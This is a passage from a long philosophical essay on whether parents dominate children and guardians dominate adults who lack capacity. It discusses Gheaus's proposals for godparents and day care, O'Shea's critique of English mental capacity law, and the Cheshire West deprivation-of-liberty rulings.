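The liberal critics Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, whom Brooks discusses, say that liberals rely mainly on exit to protect people from domination, while republicans prefer voice. An ill-treated worker can look for another job (exit) or join a union and object (voice). Children can't leave home by their own efforts, as Brooks points out, so they need voice all the more. Pettit's account of security also includes recourse, the ability to turn to the law when others wrong you.

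In 1981 Norway created the first national ombudsman for children, an independent official who speaks up for their interests, and many countries have since followed. Children can write to or telephone these officials without a parent's permission, but Norway's ombudsman had to turn away individual conflicts within a family. England's Children's Commissioner, a post that has existed since 2005, works mostly on policy and helps with individual cases chiefly when a child is in care or already deals with social services. Such officials can shame a ministry into changing its rules or help a child whose school has treated her badly, but they usually can't do anything about a father who has stopped her from seeing her friends.

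An additional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, in force since 2014, lets children complain to a UN committee. About fifty states have accepted it. Children can complain only against a state, and normally only after trying their own country's courts, so the protocol does more to correct bad family law than to protect a child from a particular parent.

Separate legal representation gives a child more direct help. Since 1974, the United States has made some federal funding conditional on states appointing a representative for every child in court proceedings over abuse or neglect. The representative may be a lawyer or a trained volunteer, and often tells the judge what they think would be best for the child, which may not be what the child wants. Some states also provide a lawyer who follows the child's instructions. Either way, the child gets a representative only once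 a case is in court, so the representative can't help the child start one.

In 1992 Gregory Kingsley, an eleven-year-old boy in Florida who had spent much of his childhood in foster care, asked a court to end his mother's parental rights so that his foster parents could adopt him. The trial judge heard him and agreed. The following year an appeal court ruled that a child could not bring such a case in his own name, but it let the result stand because adults, including his foster father, had also filed petitions.

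English law is more generous. Under the Children Act 1989, a child who has enough understanding may ask a court for permission to apply for an order about where she lives, whom she sees, or a particular question such as her schooling. If it agrees, the judge decides based on what is best for her, taking her wishes into account. But courts do not hear every dispute. In one early case, a judge refused to consider whether a teenage girl could go on holiday to Bulgaria with a friend's family because he thought the question too trivial.

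Of all these arrangements, the English one comes closest to giving a child the kind of appeal that a defendant has against a judge. But she must know about it, find a lawyer, and sue the people she lives with, so few children will use it except in desperate cases. A right of appeal can still restrain people when nobody uses it, as it does with judges who know that a higher court may read their reasons.

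If Maya lived under such a law, her parents would have less power over the Saturday visits by the time she was ten, even if she never went to court, because they would need a reason they could defend to a judge. At six she would probably be too young to apply. Her baby brother is certainly too young, so for years he will depend on another adult to notice that something is wrong and speak for him.

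## Can domination be removed from child-rearing, or only reduced?

Hardly anyone outside a family will notice a father who mocks his son's drawings, though another adult may notice a bruise. No law forbids the mockery, and an inspector is unlikely to catch it. A richer and more watchful state might catch a few more such fathers. Gheaus argues that it shouldn't try to catch them all, because parents who had no unchecked power to hurt a child couldn't give the child something more important than non-domination.

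### Why children need carers whom nobody is watching

Her argument from intimacy runs roughly as follows:

1. Children need close, lasting relationships with the people who raise them.
2. Such relationships require adults to have discretion that nobody constantly monitors.
3. Adults with that much discretion can sometimes set back a child's interests and get away with it.
4. Being able to do this is a form of domination.
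5. So children need carers who dominate them to some extent.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about discretion, which Gheaus defends partly on practical grounds. Parents make dozens of decisions a day, often with no time to think, and many of these affect their own lives as well as the child's. When Maya's father cooks dinner, he decides what both of them will eat. He also can't take long daily breaks from being a parent to pursue his own interests. Even very good parents will sometimes put a trivial wish of their own before a trivial interest of the child's, and nobody could hold them to account every time.

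People who share a life have to take turns. Two friends who like different films can agree to alternate, but a four-year-old can't make that agreement, so her mother has to impose it. Suppose the mother takes her round a garden on Sunday, though the swimming pool would have done the girl more good. Gheaus thinks leaving the mother this much discretion might not be domination, since the girl may gain more from a life shared with her mother than she loses by missing the pool.

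Intimacy also requires that parents be able to do things that are bad for the child on balance, without anyone holding them to account. Removing that power would require someone to watch parents constantly, or parents to keep censoring themselves. Gheaus follows Brighouse and Swift in thinking that no close relationship could survive either. A mother who had to justify every joke and telling-off to an inspector, for example, would soon become formal with her child.

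Gheaus distinguishes between having a power and using it, which makes the conclusion less paradoxical than it sounds. Children have an interest in being raised by people who could harm them with impunity, but no interest in being harmed. Adults are in a similar position with their friends, although, unlike children, they can end the relationship. You may be better off with a friend who knows your secrets and could ruin you by repeating them, though you would be much worse off if she did.

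The argument from intimacy is convincing about constant monitoring, but much less so about occasional checks. Social workers visit foster families regularly, and many foster children still love their foster parents. So parents must keep some unmonitored power, but the argument doesn't show how much. It also can't justify powers unrelated to intimacy, such as the right to refuse a vaccine.

### Would an orphanage be any better?

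In *Republican Families?*, Gheaus also makes the more ambitious claim that vulnerability may be part of intimacy itself. If a boy doesn't mind at all when his mother is disappointed in him, they are not close. If she is right, even perfect supervision that left family life undisturbed wouldn't solve the problem, because a mother who had no power to hurt her son's feelings couldn't be close to him.

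Abolishing the family wouldn't remove domination from child-rearing. Gheaus mentions the orphanage and the kibbutz, a type of Israeli collective settlement where children often used to sleep in communal houses under the care of trained staff. Children in such places still need somebody to love them, and a nurse who loves a child can hurt him by withdrawing that love. If none of the nurses loves him, he avoids that injury but is much worse off.

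Republicans who define domination as power over choices can resist this part of the argument. A mother who turns cold towards her son hasn't obviously removed any of his options, unless she is punishing him for choosing one of them. Gheaus can count the mother's coldness as domination because she ties domination to a child's interests. The point about monitoring is harder to resist, since unmonitored parents can also restrict a child's choices by locking doors, telling lies and forbidding friendships.

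Whether some domination is acceptable depends on what sort of value non-domination is. If it is one good among several, a child does better with loving parents and a little domination than with neither. But some republicans, including Rainer Forst, whom Gheaus cites, regard it as a constraint that no benefit can outweigh, which might mean that children have to grow up without intimacy. Gheaus finds this very hard to accept, and prefers Lovett's principle that institutions should minimise domination. She therefore has to give up the claim that domination always wrongs the person subject to it, and she considers the domination that remains in a good upbringing regrettable but justified.

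### The monopoly of care

To find out what could be removed, Gheaus turns to Robert Goodin's account of dangerous dependence. Goodin thinks that the risk of abuse becomes unacceptable when four things are true at once:

- one person has much more power than the other;
- the weaker person has a vital need for something;
- the stronger person has discretion over whether to provide it;
- the weaker person can't get it from anyone else.

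No upbringing can remove a child's need for care, the inequality of power between child and carer, or the carer's discretion. Children with as much power as their carers could refuse the care they need, and intimacy requires discretion. But children lack other carers largely because the law lets parents exclude every other adult on whom the child might rely. Gheaus calls this a monopoly of care. Pettit had already noted in 1996 that the only doctor or police officer around has a dominating power over people who may need help.

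Having two parents doesn't necessarily break the monopoly, because one of them may do nearly all the caring. Even if they share it, Gheaus counts a couple who live together as a single source of care, because their interests are closely connected. They can correct each other's mistakes, but they may also cover up for each other.

Gheaus accepts that parents must sometimes keep other people away. A newborn needs a settled feeding routine, which would be impossible if neighbours could interfere at will. But parents can also exclude people for reasons that have nothing to do with the child. Gheaus adds that society lets most adults whom parents consider a bad influence raise children of their own, so it evidently doesn't regard them as harmful. This goes too far, because the state leaves many bad parents in charge to avoid the damage of removing a child, and that is no reason to think they would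 be good for somebody else's child.

### What it costs a child to leave

In his 2010 book on domination, Lovett measured how much one person depends on another by how burdensome it would be to leave the relationship. As Blunt explains the idea, a person can be dependent if leaving would be unreasonably burdensome, even if it is possible. A worker who could find an equally good job tomorrow depends very little on her boss. Children are at the other extreme because they need continuity, and Gheaus (2017) calls the burden of moving them to a different parent enormous.

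A child might leave home only temporarily, staying with another adult for a weekend or a month while things are bad there. How hard that is depends on who is there to take her in.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary week at home is worth 100 points to a ten-year-old girl, and a week in an emergency placement with strangers is worth 20, after subtracting the upset of going there. Her loss from leaving is the value of staying minus the value of her best alternative, so if she could turn only to strangers, she would lose 80 points. If she also had a godmother who had known her since birth, and a week with her was worth 80, she would lose only 20 points by leaving.

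| Whom she can turn to | Value of her best alternative | Cost of leaving for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers only | 20 | 80 |
| A godmother who is always available | 80 | 20 |
| A godmother who is available half the time | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| A godmother whom her parents can forbid her to see | 80 or 20, as her parents decide | 20 or 80, as her parents decide |

The amount the girl would lose by leaving is also how much worse life at home could get before she would be better off going. If she has only strangers to turn to, her parents could make her week worse by up to 80 points and she would still be better off staying. If the godmother is always available, the limit is 20. But if her parents can forbid the visits, they can raise the limit again whenever they like. A loving grandmother nearby therefore does little to check parents who have the right to exclude her.

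The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Pamela Pansardi, suggests that the difficulty of leaving may not be separate from power. Perhaps one person has power over another because they control something the other can't get elsewhere. If so, the godmother reduces the parents' power itself. Weighing the difficulty of leaving means little for a baby, because he can't go anywhere by himself. An adult who knows him well would have to notice that something was wrong and take him in.

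### Day care and secular godparents

Gheaus proposes a modest reform and a more ambitious one. The modest reform would protect children's existing relationships with suitable adults. A school-age child could choose to spend Sunday morning at a museum with her teacher, or at church with a neighbour, instead of playing sport with her parents. A teenager who had fallen out badly with her parents could stay with an adult she trusted. The state could license these adults, and would only need to check that they were unlikely to harm children. This check would be far easier than identifying the best parents, and nobody who failed it would lose a child.

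The ambitious version would make sure that every child has such relationships. All children over one would regularly attend good day care, with enough well-trained staff who stayed in their jobs, and schools would employ social workers whom children could turn to in an emergency. In addition, or instead, each child would have a secular godparent, an adult who would live elsewhere and have no custody, but would have a right to spend time with the child and obligations towards her. Gheaus thinks custody should depend only on the child's interests, but in the abstract of *The best available parent* she presents parents' loss of the right to exclude others as moderating this view. It would matter less whether Maya's parents were the best available if she could also rely on other good adults.

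Maya's former nanny is an obvious candidate. Maya's parents were entitled to stop employing her, since they couldn't reasonably be required to pay her forever, but Gheaus objects to their power to prevent Maya from seeing her again. Under either reform, they could end the Saturday visits only for Maya's sake, for example if the nanny had started drinking heavily. The nanny couldn't choose Maya's school or forbid one of her friendships.

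As a formal godparent, the nanny would also have to keep seeing Maya, which matters because she could hurt Maya badly by losing interest in her. But one Saturday a month is probably too little to make her a real alternative to home. Maya would have to know that she could telephone the nanny, and that there was a bed for her if she needed one. Her baby brother has no such history with the nanny, so he would need his own godparent.

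### Can a child be close to several adults?

Some people worry that a small child can form a secure attachment to only one or two people, and that sharing her care would weaken it. Gheaus answers that children in extended families often become close to several adults.

The American Study of Early Child Care used this test on more than 1,100 infants and reported in 1997 that day care by itself did not affect how securely they were attached to their mothers. But infants whose mothers responded poorly to them were less likely to be securely attached if they also had bad day care, more than minimal hours of it, or several different arrangements. Although a second carer is supposed to help these children most, bad or unstable day care could make things worse for them.

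Early attachment also seems to matter less for later life than people often assume. *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* (2023) reports a new analysis of data from that study and another long-running American one. After the researchers adjusted for families' circumstances, the correlations between infants' attachment and their later social and emotional development were mostly between 0.05 and 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If sharing care slightly weakened a child's attachment to her mother, the long-term damage would probably be small, but the long-term benefits of a second attachment may be small too.

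Dagan and colleagues (2021) studied whether a good relationship with one parent makes up for a bad one with the other, using data on about 1,100 children from nine earlier studies. Children who were insecurely attached to even one parent had more problems such as anxiety than children who were secure with both. Aggression and similar problems were more common among children whose attachment to both parents was disorganised, meaning they had no consistent way of seeking comfort. One better relationship seemed to protect children from these problems. The study covered only mothers and fathers, so it is indirect evidence about godparents.

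Much probably depends on what the extra adult is like. *The longitudinal and concurrent relationship between caregiver sensitivity and preschool attachment* (2021) combined seven studies of 1,665 pairs of carers and preschool children. The carers of securely attached children scored about half a standard deviation higher than other carers for sensitivity, which roughly means noticing what a child needs and responding well. These studies measured sensitivity and attachment at the same time, so secure children may just be easier to respond to. Still, a godparent who visits out of duty and pays the child little attention is unlikely to help much.

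### Does day care protect children?

The best evidence that day care reduces maltreatment comes from Germany. Between 2002 and 2014, a reform raised the number of day-care places in West Germany from about one for every fifty children under three to at least one for every four. Counties expanded at different speeds, and *Preventing Child Maltreatment* (Sandner, Thomsen and Gonzalez, 2025) compares how maltreatment changed in counties that added many places and in those that added few. Each extra percentage point of coverage reduced the number of maltreatment cases in which a child had to leave home by about 1 per cent. If every point had the same effect, an expansion of 25 points would prevent roughly a fifth of such cases.

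Gheaus expects day care to deter abuse because staff might notice it. Sandner and colleagues, who did the German study, say on a poster about an earlier version of the work that day care may instead replace unsuitable care by men in families at risk. If so, it protects children mainly by giving such men less time alone with them. Officials may also leave more children at home when they know that day-care staff see them every morning. And because parents chose whether to use these places, the study can't show what would happen if the state compelled the parents who most want to keep their children out of sight.

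There is separate evidence that staff notice abuse. After Florida closed its schools in March 2020, Jason Baron and colleagues (2020) found about 15,000 fewer reports of maltreatment over two months than earlier trends predicted, a fall of 27 per cent. They attributed most of the fall to the closures. This suggests that much of what the authorities hear about children comes from adults who see them every day outside the home, although many reports turn out to be unfounded, so the 15,000 missing reports don't represent 15,000 abused children who went unnoticed.

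Better day care modestly benefits children's development. *The Impact of Process Quality in Early Childhood Education and Care* (2025) combined longitudinal studies of fifteen groups of children. The quality of children's everyday experience in day care, such as how staff treated them, had a correlation of 0.10 with their later social and emotional development, though results varied widely. Quebec's experience shows the risk of expanding day care without ensuring its quality. The province began offering places at five dollars a day in 1997. Michael Baker and colleagues (2019) found that children who grew up under this policy later had worse health, lower satisfaction with life and higher crime rates than children elsewhere in Canada.

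Since Gheaus holds that children are owed only adequate care, republicans could accept a small loss of well-being in return for less domination. The evidence suggests that good, stable day care is adequate. It doesn't support compelling children to attend whatever day care exists, and nobody has tested a national system of godparents.

### More carers or more masters?

If parents dominate a child because they can hurt her with impunity, adding a godparent seems to add another person who can do so. The child would then be no freer, just as a slave with three owners is no freer than a slave with one.

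Whether extra adults make a child freer depends on what each of them may do. Suppose that Maya wants to learn the violin. If her mother, father and godmother could each forbid it, she would need permission from all three, and the godmother would be one more master. If each could only offer her lessons, one willing adult would be enough. Gheaus wants godparents to be able to help a child without being able to give orders or exclude anyone, so she gives them a right to see the child but no custody. A godmother still adds some risk, since Maya will be hurt if she turns out to be unkind, but Maya can spend less time with her much more easily than she can leave her parents.

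The adults might also collude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lovett's idea of a latent team, a group whose members haven't agreed on a plan but can already count on one another to act together. If Maya's parents chose her godparents from their own congregation, they might all side against her when she began to doubt the religion, without discussing it. Godparents therefore have to be independent of the parents. But the adults who love a child most are often her parents' relatives and friends, so a more independent godparent may also be less devoted. The nanny is a good choice because she loves Maya and no longer works for the family.

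If the adults are independent, they may quarrel. Gheaus replies that we let divorced couples go on raising children together, which suggests that conflict harms children less than having one parent fewer. This reply is weak because a child of divorce would lose a parent she already loves. Her case doesn't show that a child should put up with quarrels for the sake of a newcomer. A better reply is that a godparent without custody has much less to quarrel about with the parents. They may disagree about plans for Saturday, but decisions about schools and surgery aren't hers to make.

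### Who appoints the godparents?

A state that required day care, licensed godparents and punished parents who refused to cooperate would have more power over families than any state has now. Poor families already have good reason to fear officials, and they might see a compulsory godparent as a caseworker assigned to them until the child turns eighteen.

Gheaus thinks her scheme would be less intrusive than the main alternative, regular visits by social workers to every home. She also quotes the philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé, who argues that because infants are so dependent, neither the family nor the state should have absolute authority over them, and each should restrict the other. Gheaus adds that the sources of power over a child must be separate as well as diverse. This condition counts against part of her own proposal, because if one ministry ran the nurseries, chose the godparents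 and investigated the parents, the child's many carers would all answer to the same authority.

The modest reform largely avoids this danger, because a court could protect Maya's existing relationship with her nanny without assigning her anyone new. But the reform would do nothing for children who have no such adult, and they need one most. Local charities or schools could find volunteers for them, with the state checking only for danger. Gheaus admits that she hasn't worked out how to find enough willing people, or how to decide which relationships are safe. She gives little weight to the worry that her reforms might put people off having children. Bans on child labour and on beating children may have done so too, she says, and nobody thinks that was a reason against them.

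### Moving to another city

Once a child relies on several adults, her parents can harm her by moving her away from the others. Gheaus accepts that parents may therefore have to lose their right to uproot a child for any reason they like. This is a real loss for republicans, because Pettit includes moving house among the basic liberties a free person should have.

Many courts already face a version of this problem when a divorced parent wants to move away with a child. They can weigh the reason for the move against the child's loss, and order visits in the holidays. If Maya's mother were offered a much better job five hundred miles away, a court could not reasonably make her refuse it to preserve one Saturday visit a month with the nanny. But it could expect her to let Maya phone the nanny and stay with her in the summer. If the parents' only reason for moving were to get rid of the nanny,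 a judge would have good grounds to stop them from taking Maya.

### Koganzon's case for strong parents

In *You're Not the Boss of Me*, the political theorist Rita Koganzon (2021) thinks that children need more exclusive parental authority. She draws on Locke and Rousseau, who defended freedom for adults but wanted parents or tutors to have firm control over children. Locke thought small children should regard their parents as "absolute governors". He and Rousseau feared that once kings and priests lost their authority over what people thought, fashion and public opinion would replace them. Children badly want other people's esteem, so whoever gives or withholds it gains authority over them. If parents don't have that authority, other children may gain it and use it to enforce conformity.

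On this view, parents should share their authority only with the few adults they approve of. They should often refuse what a child wants, so that she learns to refuse it herself and can later resist the crowd. Koganzon writes that "an open future could be preserved only by a closed childhood". She concedes that parents can abuse such authority, but thinks they can also use it well, whereas a peer group hardly can.

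Locke warned parents about the influence of servants, so he might well have kept Maya's nanny away. In Justice Everywhere's *A puzzle of liberal childrearing*, Gheaus instead complains that children are locked into relationships with very few adults, who are usually much alike, and that this makes the influences on them very arbitrary. She would like several adults to introduce a child to different values, including different religions, without any of them being able to coerce her. A child who had heard several people argue for their beliefs would be better able to resist each of them.

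Koganzon gives a good reason for adults to have authority that other children lack, but a much weaker one for two adults to have all of it. A godmother who reads with Maya on Saturdays is another adult, and she may help counter the influence of Maya's peers. Excluding her would not keep out the internet, and some parents follow fashion uncritically themselves. The argument is stronger against day care, where a child may spend all day with twenty other children and only a few adults. Anyone who shares Koganzon's worry has reason to prefer godparents to nurseries, or at least to insist on nurseries with plenty of staff.

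Koganzon, like Locke, also relies on parents' authority ending when the child grows up. That limits how long bad parents can rule, but it doesn't help a child living with them now. If Maya's parents turned against her at ten, she would have to wait eight years, and an adult they couldn't send away would help her a great deal in the meantime.

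## Do guardians of adults dominate the people they decide for?

A guardian's power over an adult seems to need more justification than a parent's power over a child. A child with bad parents is free of them at eighteen, but an adult with a bad guardian may have no such date, and she has often spent decades running her own life before the guardianship began. Yet guardians have much the same defence as parents, since most of them mean well and the law requires them to act for the person's good.

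Suppose Maya's grandmother Ruth, who is seventy-nine, has dementia. She knows her family and enjoys her garden, but she leaves the gas on and has twice given money to strangers at the door. Her son, Maya's father, wants to sell her house and move her into a care home, but Ruth wants to stay where she is.

### How an adult comes under a guardian

In most American states, Ruth's son would ask a court to make him her guardian. A judge would look at medical evidence, usually hear from a lawyer or investigator who had met her, and decide whether she lacked the capacity to make decisions. If so, the judge could transfer a few of her rights or nearly all of them, including the rights to choose where she lives, agree to medical treatment, sign contracts and spend her money. Her son would then report to the court, typically once a year. To get her rights back, Ruth would have to return to court and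 show that she no longer needed a guardian. Her son could oppose her, and might be able to pay his lawyers out of her savings.

Nobody knows exactly how many Americans live under such orders, because many states don't count them properly. The National Center for State Courts has estimated about 1.3 million.

The singer Britney Spears was under guardianship for more than thirteen years. In 2008, after she had twice gone into hospital for psychiatric treatment, a Los Angeles court gave her father control of her personal life and gave him and a lawyer joint control of her money. Under this arrangement she released four albums and performed for years in Las Vegas. In June 2021 she told the judge that the people in charge of her wouldn't let her have a contraceptive device removed, and that she hadn't known she could ask the court to end the arrangement. The judge ended it that November. Few people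 under guardianship are rich or famous, which makes her case more worrying, because someone without money or fans would have found it even harder to get out.

England and Wales seldom give one person such general power over another. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity is assessed separately for each decision, so Ruth might be able to decide whom to see but not whether to sell her house. As O'Shea explains in *A Civic Republican Analysis of Mental Capacity Law*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. A person who has capacity may decide for herself, even if her decision is unwise.

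If Ruth failed the test, her family, carers and doctors could make most decisions in her best interests without anyone appointing them. The Court of Protection can settle disputes or appoint a deputy, usually to manage money. A care home needs the local council's permission for arrangements that would deprive her of her liberty, and the permission lasts a year at most. English councils received about 332,000 requests for this permission in the year to March 2024, and about 124,000 requests were still waiting at the end of that year. New Law Journal reports that the authorities treat about 400,000 people a year in England and Wales as deprived of their liberty.

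### Powers that nobody has to use

Republicans have written even less about guardians than about parents. Pettit limits his account of social justice to "able-minded" adults. In *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, O'Shea considers this a significant gap. He thinks the great majority of people with mental illnesses or cognitive disabilities would meet Pettit's standard, but the theory still needs to cover the rest.

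The law seems to give Ruth what republicans ask for, since rules limit what other people may do to her and she can go to court if they break them. O'Shea argues that the rules still leave a good deal of arbitrary power in place, partly because they mostly give officials powers rather than duties. He imagines a social worker who begins to doubt whether an elderly woman can decide where to live, but chooses not to look into it. The woman stays at home only because the social worker lets her. If she realises this, she has a reason to please the social worker. Oddly, as O'Shea notes, she would depend less on the social worker's goodwill if she were certain to be moved, because she would gain nothing by being agreeable.

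The tests for capacity also leave room for interpretation. O'Shea discusses a court case about E, an intelligent and articulate woman with anorexia who had firmly decided to refuse tube feeding. The court held that her illness left her unable to weigh the relevant information. Psychiatrists and lawyers disagree about such cases, with some holding that a person lacks capacity only if her reasoning breaks down, and others that she can lack it even if she reasons soundly, when the values she reasons from are produced by an illness. Legal scholars have noticed that courts interpret capacity flexibly to reach the result they want. Judging a person's best interests leaves even more room for interpretation, because it depends on details of her life that no rule can list in advance.

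O'Shea objects to the part of the English test that requires an impairment of the mind or brain. A man who can't weigh information because he is furious keeps the right to decide, but a man with a psychiatric diagnosis who reasons equally badly may lose it. The second man therefore has to be more careful around doctors than the first. O'Shea would drop the diagnosis and test only what people can do. This would treat the two men equally, but it might expose the angry man to the same power. Republicans should ask how many more people the reform would expose to it.

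O'Shea accepts the possible objection that all law leaves room for judgement, as it does for police officers and parents. He is also wary of rigid rules, since carers need to respond to details that lawmakers can't foresee. But he thinks discretion has a drawback even when kind people hold it, and that lawmakers should weigh this drawback instead of assuming that good intentions remove it.

### Mealtimes and telephone calls

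Courts never review much of the power exercised over people in care. O'Shea uses the term "micro-domination" for the capacity to impose decisions on someone that are each too minor to contest in a court or tribunal but together have a major effect on her life. He quotes Darby Penney, who had been a psychiatric patient several times and felt the lack of choice most in routine matters, such as when patients ate, when they could use the telephone and whom they could spend time with. In a review of research on people with cognitive disabilities, some care home residents described "being at the whim of staff moods, behavior, and attitudes".

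If staff at Ruth's care home decided twenty small things a day for her, that would be 7,300 decisions a year. She might have a cold supper because the cook wanted to leave early, or miss a call from Maya because the nurse with the phone was busy. No judge would hear a case about either, and courts could hardly review thousands of such decisions a year.

O'Shea defends applying a theory of political freedom to matters as small as supper. He argues that many small powers can threaten someone's freedom as much as a few large ones, and that everyday choices matter more to people who live in institutions because they have so few others. He is right, and the point applies more strongly to Ruth than to Maya. A six-year-old whose parents set her bedtime has never chosen it herself and will start to in a few years, whereas Ruth has chosen her own since before her son was born.

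O'Shea suggests regular meetings where residents could challenge the home's rules. Giving Ruth her own telephone and kettle might do more, because then she wouldn't need to complain to anyone.

### Who can complain?

Pettit relies heavily on contestation, including through appeals boards and tribunals that decide cases away from public pressure, to keep power in check. O'Shea objects that this places the heaviest demands on the people least able to meet them. To contest a decision, you have to recognise that someone has wronged you, believe that your opinion counts, and have the energy to pursue the matter. Psychiatric patients often lose these things. He quotes a former patient who said that being labelled and treated "only confirmed to me I was worthless".

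He adds that professional bodies can make this worse by acting for people who might have learned to act for themselves. He would give organisations of disabled people real power over policy and reviews, and put people who have experienced mental illness on the tribunals that hear appeals against detention.

The proposal about tribunals is sensible, but Pettit has a better case for quiet, expert bodies than O'Shea allows. After a widely reported killing by a psychiatric patient, other patients might be glad that their appeals didn't depend on public debate. Political activity also can't do much for Ruth, who would forget the meeting. An organisation could speak for people like her, but its members would speak in her place, as her son does.

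De Wispelaere and Casassas (2013), in *A life of one's own*, propose that republicans guarantee disabled citizens rights to social participation, civic contribution and democratic contestation. Social participation requires laws against discrimination and whatever practical help people need to take part in ordinary life. De Wispelaere and Casassas prefer help that doesn't depend on a social worker's discretion, such as money for disabled people to hire their own assistants. An assistant you can dismiss has much less power over you than one the council sends.

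They use "civic contribution" to mean a real opportunity to contribute to society, in whatever form suits a person's abilities. They argue that people who can't contribute become second-class citizens. Civic contribution is less closely connected to domination, though people probably listen less to complaints from someone they regard as a burden.

De Wispelaere and Casassas propose a right of contestation that would let disabled people challenge in court every stage of a decision about their support, from the assessment of their needs to the quality of the help they receive. They acknowledge that going to court takes knowledge, confidence and stamina, so they also want strong advocacy services. They think officials who might have to defend their reasons in public would decide more carefully, even if few people sued.

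These rights suit Ruth less well than they suit a wheelchair user who knows what she wants. Ruth might be unable to manage the money for an assistant, and whoever managed it for her would then have the power to hire and fire that assistant. She also needs checks that happen whether or not she complains.

### The gilded cage

For twelve years, British law gave such checks to very many people. The leading decision, the UK Supreme Court's *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014), concerned two sisters with learning disabilities, known as MIG and MEG, and a man called P.

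MIG lived with a foster mother she was devoted to, and went to college every day. She had never tried to leave on her own, but her carers would have stopped her if she had. MEG lived in a small residential home, where she took tranquillisers and staff sometimes restrained her. P, who had cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome, lived in a staffed bungalow and went out often with a helper.

The court held that all three had lost their liberty, unanimously in P's case and by four votes to three for the sisters. Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment, asked whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Cheshire West* quotes her as saying, "A gilded cage is still a cage." Under her test, it made no difference that the person was content, that the home was nearly normal, or that the carers were acting for her good.

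Lady Hale's reasoning is very close to the republican argument about the kind master. MIG's carers had never had to stop her leaving, but Lady Hale looked at what they would do if she tried. She concluded that the sisters needed periodic independent checks that their arrangements were still good for them, not that they should be moved. She distinguished their situation from ordinary family life because the state was responsible for it, whereas parents impose similar limits as part of their normal role.

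The three dissenting judges thought that nobody using ordinary language would say that people living happily in a family home had lost their liberty.

### The court changes its mind

On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled the judgment in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). They held that courts must consider a person's whole situation, including how normal her home is, what the restrictions are for and how she experiences them. In difficult cases, judges should ask how closely her situation resembles imprisonment in a cell. A person who lacks the legal capacity to decide where to live can still validly consent to her living arrangements if she has a basic awareness of them and can show whether she is happy with them.

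According to the summary by Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), the court in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* now thought that neither sister had lost her liberty. MIG was happy and her home was as normal as possible. The same was true of MEG on the whole, despite her outbursts, the tranquillisers and the occasional restraint. The judges left P's case open. They also held that a person is not deprived of liberty if her condition leaves her unable even to form the idea of leaving. That resembles the argument that no one can dominate a newborn, and it likewise covers only people who can't make even an incompetent choice.

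The new approach has some merit. The judges objected to a rule that no adult without capacity could count as consenting, however clearly she expressed her feelings, just because some others could not express theirs. They gave weight to objections as well as contentment, so if Ruth kept saying she wanted to go home, a court would usually find that the care home was depriving her of her liberty. Assessments can also be intrusive, and thousands of them concerned people who were happy where they were.

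For a republican, though, you can be happy with an arrangement and still be under someone's arbitrary power. Whether MIG's carers dominate her depends on what checks remain on their power. The ruling doesn't settle this, because the court was interpreting Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects physical liberty. The judges said that wanting to guarantee regular reviews was no reason to stretch the meaning of "deprivation of liberty", and they relied on other protections, including people's rights to outside reviews and to have their views considered.

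O'Shea's criticism of contestation is a serious problem for the new test. The court said that a resident who understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object, but doesn't, can count as having tacitly agreed. O'Shea quotes an American government report finding that many psychiatric patients give up protesting after years in a system that ignores their wishes. A badly run home could therefore make its residents look as if they consented. The judges tried to guard against this by saying that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt, and that sedatives may make silence less meaningful. But the first people in a position to notice doubt about whether Ruth is content will often be those whose work is easier if she is.

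Opinion on the ruling is sharply divided. Mind's *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'* sets out the objections of three charities that took part in the case, and Open Justice Court of Protection's *AGNI* (2026) argues that the ruling moves away from a universal idea of liberty. Davidson (2026), in *A gilded cage is no longer a cage*, asks whether flexibility has deprived vulnerable adults of vital safeguards. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources*, by a barrister who acted for the Attorney General, suggests that people worried about the judgment should work out how to make the other safeguards the court relied on work as promised.

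The judges also mentioned the unjust costs of the old test. Cost is a fair consideration, but O'Shea shows how it can mislead republicans. If justice meant minimising the total amount of domination, as Lovett holds, a state could neglect people with severe cognitive disabilities because the money needed to protect them would protect more people elsewhere. O'Shea finds this unacceptable because it hardly treats them as equal members of society.

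The British government issued guidance on 15 June 2026, and Northern Ireland's health department followed nine days later. Existing authorisations remain valid, though the Court of Protection expects fewer new applications. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers about their plans in July and sent further questions after they replied in September. The British Institute of Human Rights said in *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies* that it expected a consultation in 2026 on the Liberty Protection Safeguards. Parliament passed the safeguards in 2019 to replace the present system of authorisations, but ministers shelved them.

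Parliament had meanwhile passed the Mental Health Act 2025, which will let psychiatric patients in England and Wales choose the person who can object to their detention or seek their discharge. Until now the law has assigned them a relative from a fixed list, so a patient's representative could be somebody she feared. Ministers plan to bring the Act into force over several years.

### Helping someone decide

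The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities suggests a more radical reform. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and states must give them the support they need to use it.

The committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. As *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* explains, the committee counts an arrangement as substitute decision-making if it removes a person's legal capacity, even for one decision, lets someone else appoint a representative against her will, and bases the representative's decisions on her objective best interests rather than her own will and preferences. Support must be voluntary, respect her preferences, and be available however severe her disability.

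English law seems incompatible with this because it lets others overrule a person who fails the capacity test, as *The Implications of Meno's Paradox for the Mental Capacity Act 2005* points out. *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts* (Stavert, 2021) notes continuing debate about whether equality requires states to abolish all substitute decision-making. Spain largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2021. Ireland began replacing wardship with graded forms of support in April 2023, and originally gave the courts three years to review every existing ward's case.

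An American case shows how much difference support can make. Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down's syndrome, wanted to live with two friends who had employed her in their shop. Her mother and stepfather wanted guardianship so that she would stay in a group home. In 2013 a judge made the friends her guardians for only one year and told them to help her learn to make her own decisions with support.

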